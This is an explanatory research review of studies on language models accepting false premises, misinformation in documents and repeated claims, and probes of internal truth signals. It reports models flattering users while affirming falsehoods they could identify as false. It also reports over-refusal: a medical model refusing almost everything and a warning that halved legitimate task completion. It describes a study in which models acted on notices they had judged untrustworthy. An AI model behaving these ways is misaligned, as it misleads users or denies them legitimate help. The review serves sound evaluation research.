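Chen, Gao and colleagues describe this as a successful balance, because the models explained that the requests they refused might be unrealistic. That seems generous, since a hospital would struggle to use a program that refused a quarter or more of its genuine safety notices. Twenty requests are too few for a precise estimate, but both models refused more of them than before training. Scores on ten general and medical benchmarks barely changed, so those benchmarks would not have shown the problem.

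All five models date from 2023 and 2024, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on current models. Newer models have been tested on other kinds of false premises, but usually without such a clear check of their knowledge.

### How many failures happen despite knowledge

Comparing a model's answers to direct and loaded questions gives a rough idea of how much ignorance contributes to its accepting false claims. In *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025) collected false claims that circulate online, such as that people need to avoid harmful radiation from 5G towers. They asked 15 models about the claims directly, in multiple-choice questions with the options true, false and "I don't know", and also asked them questions that assumed the claims, such as how far from a 5G tower one should live.

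Llama 3.1 70B got 81.8% of the direct questions right, but 57% of its replies to the loaded questions accepted the false claim and built on it. If the model knew that 81.8% of the claims in the loaded questions were false, and failed on all the others, ignorance would explain at most 18.2 of the 57 percentage points. At least 38.8 points, or about two-thirds of the failures, would then involve claims the model knew were false. This is only a rough bound, because the direct questions also included true claims, and the model could have guessed some answers correctly from the three options.

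What the models knew still affected how often they accepted false claims. Three smaller models accepted them more often when their probabilities for the direct answers were more evenly spread, a sign of uncertainty. All the models also did much worse on false claims from 2025, most of which appeared after their training ended.

In the German study of party positions mentioned earlier, GPT-4o consistently rejected false premises in only about half of the cases where it could state the party's position correctly, though some of its other replies were vague and did not accept the premise. When it was consistently wrong about a party's position, it accepted the false premise all three times in 85.42% of cases. Lachenmaier and colleagues point out that the model accepted false premises when it had the position wrong more reliably than it rejected them when it had the position right.

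A model's readiness to reject a false claim can also depend on the claim's subject. GPT-4o rejected false premises about the far-right AfD more readily than those about other parties, even when its knowledge was weak. Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that the model may be imitating people, who tend to challenge claims about controversial subjects. A routine document such as a maintenance report may get less scrutiny than a political question.

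Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, presented falsehoods about 25 facts to Minerva 7B, an Italian model, wording each falsehood's prompt in five ways. When a question presupposed the falsehood and asked about something else, the model accepted it for 18 of the facts. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model accepted it for only one to four facts, depending on the wording. So the model could resist at least 14 of those 18 falsehoods when asked for the truth.

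These figures aren't comparable, since the studies used different models, facts and criteria for counting a fact as known. But in each study, the model accepted many false claims that it could identify as false when asked.

### Failing to notice the premise

The wording results suggest that inattention is a large part of the problem. Guo and colleagues put the same false claims into several kinds of question. Some stated the claim openly without asking whether it was true, and others only presupposed it. Models did worst on the presupposed claims, spreading the falsehood in about 60% of replies. Inattention would explain this, since an unstated claim is easier to miss. Reluctance to disagree doesn't easily explain, on its own, why models would contradict a claim more often when the user states it openly.

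Asking a model to check the premise doesn't always help. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used real questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which had a false premise. Several small open models answered the false-premise questions as fluently as the others. When asked outright whether the questions were sound, they mostly answered yes. Qwen2.5 7B's average soundness score was 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for those with a false premise. Being asked outright removes most of the social reason to agree, so these models had probably either missed the error or never learned the fact, though the test didn't distinguish between the two.

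In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) largely removed the need for stored knowledge by putting the evidence in the prompt. They gave 11 models information about a user and some products or other items, then a flawed recommendation request. One user wanted a book with type larger than 12 points, but the data didn't include type sizes. Some requests contradicted the data, while others were ambiguous or asked for something the system couldn't do.

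Three recent models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were given the facts but flagged only 58–60% of the flawed requests, often answering as if nothing were wrong. When they flagged one, they were usually right about the cause, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.92 out of 1. Pasting the definition of a dravel above a request for oiling instructions therefore might not be enough to make a model object.

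By contrast, wording and subject can make an older model look much better. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), a companion to the German study, OpenAI's GPT model rejected 84.08% of false presuppositions. In the main study, 38.1% of all replies did so. A single rejection rate is therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle a different set of questions.

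### Nonsense questions for newer models

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench has tested many newer models. Its 100 nonsensical questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics use real professional vocabulary. Three models grade each reply green if it clearly rejects the premise, amber if it raises a problem but still engages with the premise, and red if it treats the question as valid. Only a green reply counts as a rejection here.

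In early 2026, Arena, a site that compares AI models, published results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The share of green replies ranged from 2% to 91%. Here are some of the best results for each company, with two weak ones for comparison.

| Model | Clear rejections |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent version (xAI) | 67% |
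| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 2% |

Newer models didn't always score higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37%, below its predecessor. In May 2026, Gostev's project page, *BullshitBench v2* by petergpt, added the chat version of GPT-5.5. That model clearly rejected 34 of the questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27.

General knowledge is unlikely to explain such large differences. DeepSeek V3.2 is bigger than Qwen 3.5 but scored 65 points lower, and the score for Anthropic's models rose from 43% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% with Sonnet 4.6. Arena concludes that developers can train models to reject nonsense. The drug-name experiment supports this, since a few hundred examples changed how two models responded.

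But a model can recognise a problem and still get a red grade, as Ashita Orbis points out in a critique also titled *BullshitBench v2*. When one question used the invented term "fiduciary intensity", Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this was not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring system around it. Orbis searched the red replies for explicit signs of recognition and found them in 194 of 3,242, or 6%. The search used fixed phrases, so it could have missed replies that expressed doubt in other words or counted replies that used those phrases without expressing doubt.

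The red grade is still reasonable for that reply, because the user ends up with a method for measuring something that doesn't exist. But it would be wrong to conclude from the grade that the model noticed nothing.

### Contradicting a definition and making no sense

A nonsensical question doesn't have to contradict a definition. Of the 13 techniques Gostev used to write the questions, the one he calls a misapplied mechanism probably comes closest to contradicting one, because it applies a real process where it doesn't belong. For example, a model could use the definition of a dravel to reject a question about how impeller wear reduces a dravel's flow.

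"Fiduciary intensity" has no definition to contradict. The model has to suspect that the term is invented because it can't recall anything about it, though it may have seen some real terms just as rarely. In another example, from AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"*, a user asks how much of the variation in a company's quarterly earnings comes from the font weight of its invoices and how much from the colours of its financial dashboards. All of these things exist, and no definition rules out a connection between them. To reject the question, the model needs some sense of what could plausibly affect earnings.

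The overall scores combine all 13 techniques, and the benchmark doesn't first check whether a model can define the terms. The scores of 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 48% for GPT-5.4 therefore don't measure how often these models use definitions to reject false claims. A model could be good at spotting pompous nonsense and still accept a plain, plausible sentence about a dravel's impeller.

Questions about things that don't exist are a separate difficulty. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on users' own devices with 110 false-premise questions, such as questions about the properties of nonexistent things. The model made up an answer to 69.1% of them. It refused only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions, so its willingness to answer would have looked like a strength if the test had included only those. A direct knowledge check would be little use for questions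 about nonexistent things, since there is no fact for the model to recall.

### Whether more reasoning helps

On BullshitBench, more written reasoning often made models worse at catching false premises. Ashita Orbis compared 25 models at different reasoning settings and found that more reasoning helped 8, hurt 11 and made no significant difference to 6. Reasoning gives a model a chance to recall a definition before it answers, but Arena suggests that training in reasoning rewards models for solving whatever problem they are given, so they use extra reasoning to answer the problem rather than to question it.

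Orbis offers another explanation. With more reasoning, Claude's replies became slightly shorter on average, while other models' replies became longer, and longer replies tended to get lower grades. The grader has to judge whether the answer outweighs the objection, so a reply with a correct objection can get a low grade if the rest of it is long. But the correlation between the change in length and the change in score was only −0.38, and accepting the question may be what makes a reply longer, because the model then has more to write about.

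*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) graded factual accuracy instead, using questions that presupposed a claim with increasing strength.

| Model | Reasoning | Weakest presupposition | Strongest presupposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | Off | 59.5% | 44.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Medium | 70.6% | 54.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Off | 68.0% | 61.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | On | 68.2% | 67.3% |
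| Qwen 3 32B | Off | 71.1% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | On | 72.2% | 69.0% |

Reasoning improved accuracy in every comparison in the table. It nearly eliminated the effect of a strong presupposition on the smaller Qwen model, but GPT-OSS still lost 16 points, slightly more than without reasoning. For GPT-OSS, reasoning seems to have improved recall in general without making the model less susceptible to presuppositions. These figures may understate how much a presupposition lowers accuracy on false claims, because they also include true claims, for which agreeing with the user gives the right answer.

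The two sets of results may be compatible, because reasoning could make a model more accurate about facts while also making its replies longer and more accommodating. In *RPCBench*, the models' criticism was best at a medium length of reasoning and got worse when the reasoning was very long.

### Prompting models to check every premise

If models often have the relevant fact but fail to use it, telling them to check for false claims might help, even without naming the fact. Guo and colleagues had models first judge whether a question contained misinformation, and if a model judged that it did, they added a warning to the instructions for the reply. This improved GPT-4's handling of false premises by 13.4%, and giving it search results improved it by 15.7%. More than half of the replies from the models they tried still accepted the falsehood or failed to correct it properly.

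They also tested questions with true premises, because a model that disputed everything would have done well on the false ones. The models still answered the true-premise questions reasonably well. Checking presuppositions poorly can do more harm. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) states in its full title that weak verification of presuppositions degrades performance on general questions.

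Training may be a better way to get models to object to false claims. Tulu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose further training included questions with false premises, corrected the falsehoods in Guo and colleagues' test over 12% more often than Llama did. The training questions were about other subjects, so the habit of objecting carried over to facts that were not in that training, as it did with the drug names.

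## False claims placed in documents and repeated in conversation

A user who mentions "my dravel's impeller" gives the model little reason to believe that dravels have impellers. A service manual that lists the impeller as part 14 gives it a better reason, because its writer had presumably seen the pump. A user who repeats the claim four times adds no evidence, only more text that assumes it. Researchers have tested models on false claims placed in documents and on claims repeated in conversation, mostly using medical errors, invented film scenes and propaganda.

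### Medical errors in discharge notes and on Reddit

Omar, Sorin and colleagues ran the largest test of false claims in documents and published it in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing false medical information, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes three kinds of material: real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians. One of the false recommendations told patients with a bleeding oesophagus to drink cold milk.

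The neutral prompt asked the models to review a recommendation and indicate whether it contained anything medically incorrect. They still accepted the false claim in 50,108 of 158,000 neutral prompts (31.7%), according to HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*. The rate was 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for social media posts. It was also low for the physicians' cases, so the overall rate depends heavily on how many prompts came from discharge notes.

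Acceptance rates varied more between models than between documents. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, and the small Gemma 3 4B accepted 63.6%. Models with extra medical training did worse than general ones. Most current models are larger and newer than the ones tested, so they would probably accept false claims less often than these averages suggest.

Models accepted false claims more often in discharge notes than in Reddit posts, but the two sets of claims were different. Physicians made up the errors in the notes, while the posts contained myths already in circulation, including one about inserting garlic rectally. Training text probably includes many rebuttals of popular myths, but very few of the physicians' made-up advice to avoid citrus before a laboratory test. Science-Based Medicine incorrectly reports that the notes and posts contained the same claims, which would have made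 the result strong evidence that the type of document matters.

The 37-point gap therefore doesn't separate the effect of document type from the effects of how familiar and plausible the claims were. The physicians' cases are also evidence that style isn't the whole explanation, because they were clinical too and the models rarely accepted the errors in them. The comparison can't support the conclusion of Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, that the way a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. A better test would put the cold milk claim in a Reddit post and the garlic claim in a discharge note.

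Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of naming a source while holding the claims fixed. They showed 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event. Then they named a source for each table and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. Repeating the less credible source's version could reverse the preference. When the researchers added the option "can't be answered", most models still chose a side in most cases, though nothing in the prompt settled the question.

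A source's name can therefore sway a model when the claim stays the same, which makes it more plausible that a hospital's letterhead would too. But because the facts were invented, the models had no stored knowledge to weigh against the source. (This preference also concerns sources named in the context, whereas the experiments with random tags concerned sources a model had learned to rely on in training.)

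### Bad arguments that made models more careful

Omar and colleagues also presented each claim in ten other ways, each based on a common fallacy. They expected to learn how far rhetoric could mislead the models, but eight of the ten fallacies lowered acceptance or made no significant difference. These are the results for the fallacy with the largest effect and for the two that raised acceptance:

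| How the prompt presented the claim | False claims accepted |
|---|---|
| Neutral request to look for errors | 31.7% |
| Many people support it | 11.9% |
| A senior clinician endorses it | 35% |
| Ignoring it could have serious consequences | 34% |

Wide support for a recommendation is, if anything, weak evidence in its favour. Mentioning that support also adds no medical information, so the drop of almost 20 points can't come from the models learning anything about milk or bleeding. Perhaps such phrases appear so often next to bad advice in the training text that they act as a warning. The models may then have used medical knowledge that they hadn't used with the neutral prompt, just as permission to refuse led GPT-4 to object to misleading letters about drugs.

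The models may instead have become more likely to reject any claim. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* notes that all the prompts carried misinformation, so the test couldn't detect such a bias. One medical model accepted 0% of the false claims, but Dennstädt explains in *Medical False Statements* that it had refused to answer almost everything. When asked whether a neutral prompt contained a fallacy, the models also wrongly said yes up to 62% of the time.

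The wording of the questions may have mattered as well. In the published example of a neutral prompt, the question is whether the recommendation contains anything incorrect, so a model accepts the claim by answering no. In the example with the senior clinician, the question is whether the statement is correct, so accepting it means answering yes. A model that tends to answer no would accept more claims under the first wording, whatever the argument. If the prompts for the other fallacies also used the second wording, that tendency could explain some of the surprising improvement.

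### Film scenes that never happened

Omar and colleagues couldn't easily tell whether a model had accepted a claim because it didn't know the claim was false. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), addressed this problem by having each model write the false claims itself. For each of 1,000 popular films and 1,000 novels, a model wrote two events that happen in the story and two that don't. In a separate query, it judged whether each event happened, with "I don't know" as an option. Then, in a conversation about the film or novel, a simulated user described the two false events as favourite scenes.

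The table gives the results for films. The last column is a lower bound calculated from the other two. Gemini, for example, failed to judge 6.37% of its statements correctly. Half the statements were false, so it failed on at most 12.7% of the false ones. In conversation it accepted 58.7% of the false scenes, and scenes it had correctly marked as false account for at least 45.9 percentage points of that.

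| Model | Own statements judged correctly | False scenes accepted in conversation | Accepted after marking them false |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 90.7% | 64.6% | At least 45.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.6% | 58.7% | At least 45.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 13.3% | At least 10.7% |
| Grok 4 | 96.7% | 11.2% | At least 4.5% |

Claude Opus 4 accepted very few of the scenes. The results for novels were similar, but the models resisted false claims well in a small trial with 162 of the most-cited research papers. The models had probably learned much more about these widely discussed papers than about a typical film.

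For Gemini and DeepSeek, then, ignorance explains only a minority of the failures. It is harder to say whether they noticed the errors during the conversation. The earlier check was explicitly about truth and listed true and false events together, which makes the false ones easier to spot, whereas in the conversation a user was sharing a favourite moment. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* quotes a researcher saying that models can internally recognize a claim as false and still affirm it, but the experiment shows only that they recognized it in a different query.

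Some replies do look like reluctance to disagree. When a user described a murder that isn't in the film *Parasite*, DeepSeek explained what really happens and then called the user's version a "brilliant observation". Gemini often praised the user's choice of scene and gave reasons why it was so powerful.

Most of the scenes also have no ground truth. A model might have written a "false" event that is in the film, in which case agreeing with the user would be right. The five models mostly agreed with one another when they judged the statements, so this probably didn't happen often enough to change the overall results.

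In a simpler test, the researchers asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference" in each film, then asked again more explicitly. They could check the answers against screenplays and subtitles, which mention Hitler or the Nazis in about 12% of the films. GPT-5 confirmed such a scene in 89% of the films with a mention and, by calculation from the published figures, in about 65% of those without one. For Claude Opus 4, the figures were 30% and about 7%.

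Claude was clearly less willing than GPT-5 to invent a scene, but it also denied most of the real ones. The difference between its rates for real and invented scenes was 23 points, compared with 24 for GPT-5. On this measure, the two models were about equally good at telling the films apart, and Claude mainly denied scenes more often. The same tendency could go undetected in the main experiment, because the simulated user never described a true scene.

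GPT-5 also did much worse with false remarks about Hitler than with its own false scenes. One likely reason is that the false scenes often contradict a plot the model has learned. If a user says that the escaped prisoner in *The Shawshank Redemption* is recaptured, the film's ending contradicts this. Nothing in a plot summary rules out a passing remark about Hitler, so the model would need to know every line of the film to reject the claim. A definition is more like a plot, because a device defined as having no moving parts can't have an impeller.

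### Repeating the claim

The average rate of agreement across 12 models rose from 41% to 53% with the second question about Hitler, although the user had offered no evidence between the two questions. The rate is cumulative, so it could not have fallen.

A 2026 University of Arizona study tested seven models from 2022 to 2025 in longer conversations. When a conversation contained repeated false statements, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least likely. All seven models did worse on obscure topics. This fits the evidence from fine-tuning that a model resists a false claim better when it has learned many facts that conflict with it. It also suggests that models may have trouble rejecting false claims about dravels.

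Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement during a conversation, which the researchers call reverberation. This is another sign that a single question is a poor test of recall. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable, but mainly because it tended to give sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably, so its ranking probably reflects its tone more than its knowledge.

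Four of the models corrected their errors every time they were given a second chance. This suggests that they already had the right information, but a second chance also hints that the first answer was wrong, and on a yes-or-no question a model can correct an error just by switching its answer. A fair test would also offer a second chance after correct answers and count how many the model abandons.

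A user who keeps insisting on a wrong answer both expresses disagreement and puts that answer into the context. *Not One Belief* (2026) separates the two and finds that, for short factual answers, the presence of the wrong answer accounts for almost all of the effect. If so, "sycophancy" may be a misleading name for part of the problem, since a manual can put the same wrong answer into the context without any social pressure.

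*Not One Belief* also tests whether an error persists when the user starts a new chat, which helps show whether the conversation caused it. A conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so an error that appears only after the user's claims comes from the context. If the model makes the same error in a fresh chat with no saved memory, the user didn't teach it that error. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) asks GPT-4o mini the original question again without the persuasive messages and takes a changed answer as proof that the model's belief really changed. But if none of the conversation remains in the context, a changed answer can only mean that the model's answers were already unstable.

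A long context can affect a model even when nobody is arguing with it. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated views shifted most in debates and persuasion, while Claude 4 Sonnet's were more vulnerable to reading and research. These were views rather than checkable facts, so the results show only that reading, like pressure, can shift a model's stated views.

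### Propaganda and the effect of web search

The most favourable recent result comes from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, chose 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. In July, they asked six popular chatbots with web access two questions about each story. One question was neutral, such as whether something had happened, and the other assumed that it had.

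The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six challenged the premise. The standard for a debunking was fairly strict, since a response had to be correct at the beginning, analyse the claim or its source accurately, and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on one question because it presented a fake magazine report as real and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph.

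NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, which failed if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than both, although they too debunked the stories more than half the time.

These results conflict with the medical ones less than they seem to. Most of the stories were newer than the models' training, so the models could rarely identify them as false directly from stored knowledge. The chatbots had to find reports and decide which to trust. General knowledge, such as which outlets a government controls, helps with that, but the test mainly measures how well chatbots search and weigh sources.

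Search also may not always help. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* describes an earlier NewsGuard audit of controversial news topics. In August 2024, chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time and declined to answer 31% of the time. A year later, with live web access, they always answered and repeated false claims 35% of the time. If all the other responses were debunks, the share of debunks rose from 51% to 65%, and web access led to more right answers as well as more wrong ones because the chatbots stopped declining.

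The sources chatbots find online also affect their answers. Lawfare describes chatbots repeating false corruption stories as fact and citing Russian propaganda sites. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed responses than in its successful ones. The choice of chatbots also makes the result look better. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reports that in another NewsGuard audit, seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time.

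On 28 August 2026, two days before NPR's report, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) published a much less flattering analysis. Several models had given it misinformation about AI-generated images, wars and royal quarrels, in some cases after Full Fact had published its own articles on the claims. Publishing a correction online therefore doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will find or use it.

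The two tests' results are compatible. NPR's average implies roughly 45 failures in 180 responses, which is enough for a long list of bad examples. Full Fact also asked about fake images, and a model often can't use a definition or a stored fact to tell that an image is fake.

Search would help a model reject a false claim about a dravel if a good definition were online and the model looked for it. A question about a disputed news story gives the model a more obvious reason to search than a service log does. With a log, the model may need to doubt the mention of an impeller before it looks anything up.

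### When to trust a document over stored knowledge

Sometimes a model should believe the document. Its training ended on some date, and the document may be newer, or the author may have seen something that the model could not have learned about. Bayes' rule gives a rough guide:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(document makes the claim if true) / P(document makes the claim if false)

Suppose a model's stored knowledge gives a claim a 5% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 19. A source that is 20 times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false raises the odds to 20 to 19, or just over 50%. If the initial chance were one in a thousand, the same source would raise it to only about 2%.

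The starting odds should depend on how easily the fact could have changed. A document that names a new president of a country is unremarkable a year after training ended. Definitions change more slowly, and a dravel with an impeller wouldn't be a dravel in the old sense. Still, a manufacturer could start selling a "Dravel 4" that has one. A good answer would then give the manual's instructions and mention that the pump doesn't fit the usual definition.

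A model should also weigh the evidence in a document, but that evidence can be fabricated. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) found that one piece of carefully refined false evidence substantially raised GPT-5's belief scores for a false claim. False evidence also changed models' responses to practical questions, such as whether to get vaccinated.

Much research on retrieval, where a system gives a model documents to answer from, treats following the document as the goal. *FIDES* (2026) replaces names in passages with wrong ones and counts it as a failure when a model returns to its stored answer. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), models turned structured facts into sentences, and a model acting as judge rated the sentences only 0.05 points less faithful, on a five-point scale, when the facts were false. That is good for a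 tool meant to report what a database contains. A misinformation test would count some of the same behaviour as a failure, so developers who train only for faithfulness may be training models not to object to false claims.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) argues that this difference in tasks explains some contradictory findings. Models tend to follow a single document that contradicts what they learned. In one experiment the paper reviews, a model followed such a document when it appeared alone, but resisted it when the model had first seen evidence for its stored answer. The model may have followed the lone document because it hadn't recalled the conflicting fact, not because it had judged the document to be better. But the supporting evidence could itself have persuaded the model, so the experiment doesn't settle this.

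Tests could distinguish a model that defers to a document from one that fails to notice the conflict by asking different questions about the same document. After checking the model's recall without the document, the tester would ask what the document claims, whether the claim is true, and what to do about the pump. If the model repeats the impeller claim only in answer to the first question, it is reporting the document correctly. If it also answers that the claim is true, it may have deferred or missed the conflict. Its explanation may help show which, since "the manual may describe a newer design" refers to the conflict and "yes, according to section 3" doesn't.

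A second check would vary the date and source of the document. A model that weighs evidence should accept a contradicting claim more readily from a recent manufacturer's manual than from an old forum post, and more readily about a price than about a definition. The test would also have to show that the source matters less when the model's stored knowledge is strong. A preference for the manufacturer alone would not be enough, because Schuster and colleagues found such preferences even when the models had no relevant knowledge. The test would also need accurate documents, including some with surprising but true updates.

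Even a model that distrusts a document may act on it. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had five models rate the trustworthiness of false notices before handling a user's request with simulated tools, such as one for making payments. When the models had rated a notice untrustworthy, they still took the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. The notices came from fictional organizations, so the models couldn't have used stored facts to recognize them as false, but models could fail to act on their judgement just as often when the false claim is about a dravel.

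Without the rating step, harmful actions were 15 percentage points more common on average, so asking for a judgement changed the behaviour the researchers wanted to measure. A warning about false notices reduced harmful actions further in most of the models. Gemini 3.6 Flash's harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of legitimate requests it completed also fell, from 89% to 48%.

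## Whether models register a falsehood internally

When a model writes the steps for oiling a dravel's impeller, the answer doesn't show whether the model missed the error or detected it and carried on, but its written reasoning sometimes does. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), models judged definitions that researchers had falsified, for example by removing information. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a falsified definition that at least one model without written reasoning rejected. Sometimes a model had filled in the missing information itself. In other cases, it mentioned the problem in its reasoning but accepted the definition anyway.

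Many answers include no such reasoning, so researchers also look for traces of the error in the model's internal activity. They have found signals of falsehood and impossibility in many open models, including some that still answer as if nothing were wrong. But the probes that read these signals often stop working when the format changes.

### How a linear probe works

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B). To build a truth probe, researchers run the model on statements known to be true or false and record the activations, usually at the final full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. They then look for a direction, a set of weights that gives true statements high scores and false ones low scores.

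Suppose the list had only two numbers, and four statements produced these activations:

| Statement | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A triangle has three sides. (true) | (3, 1) | 8 |
| Paris is in France. (true) | (5, 3) | 12 |
| A triangle has five sides. (false) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain. (false) | (1, 4) | −1 |

The true statements average (4, 2) and the false ones (1, 3). The difference, (3, −1), is the direction, so the score is three times the first number minus the second. True statements score 10 on average and false ones 0, so the dividing line is halfway between, at 5. If "A dravel's impeller needs oil" produces (2, 4), its score is 3 × 2 − 4 = 2, which is below 5, so the probe classifies it as false.

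The probe has to be tested on statements it wasn't trained on, because with thousands of numbers per statement, it can find a direction that separates true from false in almost any small training set. Researchers usually report the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one has 0.

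### Reading a signal and changing it

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about truth, but not that the model uses it. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced Llama 3.1 8B's weights with random ones and found that the AUROC of their probes fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. The signal must therefore come from the model's training, but the layers that produce the answer might still not use it.

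Researchers can test whether the direction influences the answer by changing the activations while the model is answering. In the example, adding (3, −1) to the impeller claim's (2, 4) gives (5, 3), the same activation as "Paris is in France". If the model then objects to the claim less often, and adding a random vector of the same size has no such effect, the direction influences the answer. The added vector may be larger than any change that happens naturally, so the test doesn't establish that the direction normally has this effect.

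Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, tested models on questions that have no valid answer. For instance, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but a model may answer that it is 0. In 11 open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction in activation space separated impossible maths and code questions from answerable ones before the model had written anything, with an average AUROC of 0.939.

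They then compared this direction with the one that makes models refuse harmful requests. The cosine between the two averaged 0.087, on a scale where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. The signal for an impossible question therefore seems to have little connection with the training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests.

Adding the impossibility direction made models more likely to object to answerable questions, and subtracting it made them less likely to object to impossible ones. In Mistral 7B, the share of answers that changed was 33 to 44 percentage points higher than with a random direction. The other three models gave less consistent results, and large adjustments often made their output degenerate. Still, this is good evidence that a model can register a problem through a signal that can change its answer, yet answer as if there were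 no problem. The LessWrong post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports a similar separation in Llama 3.1 8B between whether a question has an answer and whether the model declines to answer.

There is much less evidence about false premises, which are closer to the dravel problem. For these, Du and Hu tested only whether the signal was detectable, with AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.90. They did not try changing the activations.

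### Improbable, impossible and nonsensical events

Most false reports describe events, unlike a maths question that breaks a formal rule. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied sentences about four kinds of event. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, and with fire impossible. Chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable, because the sentence makes no sense in any possible world.

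For each pair of categories, the researchers found a direction by averaging the differences between the activations for matched sentences. They fitted these directions on one set of sentences and tested them on three others, which included different kinds of impossibility, such as someone being born with two wings. The test was to tell which of two sentences belonged to which category, so guessing would score 50%.

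The study covered 11 models from the GPT-2, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions distinguished the categories at least as well as the probability that the model gave the sentence. They also did better than random directions and the directions in which the activations varied most. Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* (2026) reports roughly 85% accuracy even for categories as similar as improbable and impossible. Results for the smaller models were mixed.

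The comparison with sentence probability matters because a model might register only that some words rarely appear together. Some test pairs therefore contrasted nonsense made of related words, such as "The scientific research was funded by the microscope," with a sentence that is merely unlikely, such as the same one with "traveler" in place of "microscope." The internal directions reliably got such pairs right, while sentence probability systematically failed on them.

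The directions also reflected how people disagree. Lepori and colleagues used them to predict what share of people would call an event possible, leaving out each event in turn when they fitted the prediction. These are some of their examples for Gemma 2 9B:

| Event | People who called it possible | Predicted from internal directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
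| Clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The evidence that models use these directions is weaker. With no push, the smaller Gemma 2 2B suggested fixing a car with a hammer and a screwdriver. When pushed towards the improbable, it suggested a rubber band, among other things, and when pushed towards the impossible, it suggested a broken mirror. But the researchers compared these results only with no push, and a push in a random direction might also have made the sentences stranger.

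The event sentences depended on common knowledge about heat, animals and objects, which appears in far more training text than the definition of a dravel does. A model that can tell snow from fire may therefore still register nothing odd about oiling an impeller, which is routine for most pumps.

### Contradictions and violated definitions

In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) used statements that fail because of their meaning or logic. One described a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. Others were paradoxes, such as "This sentence is false", or philosophical puzzles with no settled answer. Each of the 17 cases had an original statement, three rewordings and a similar statement that made sense, such as one describing a square drawn inside a circle.

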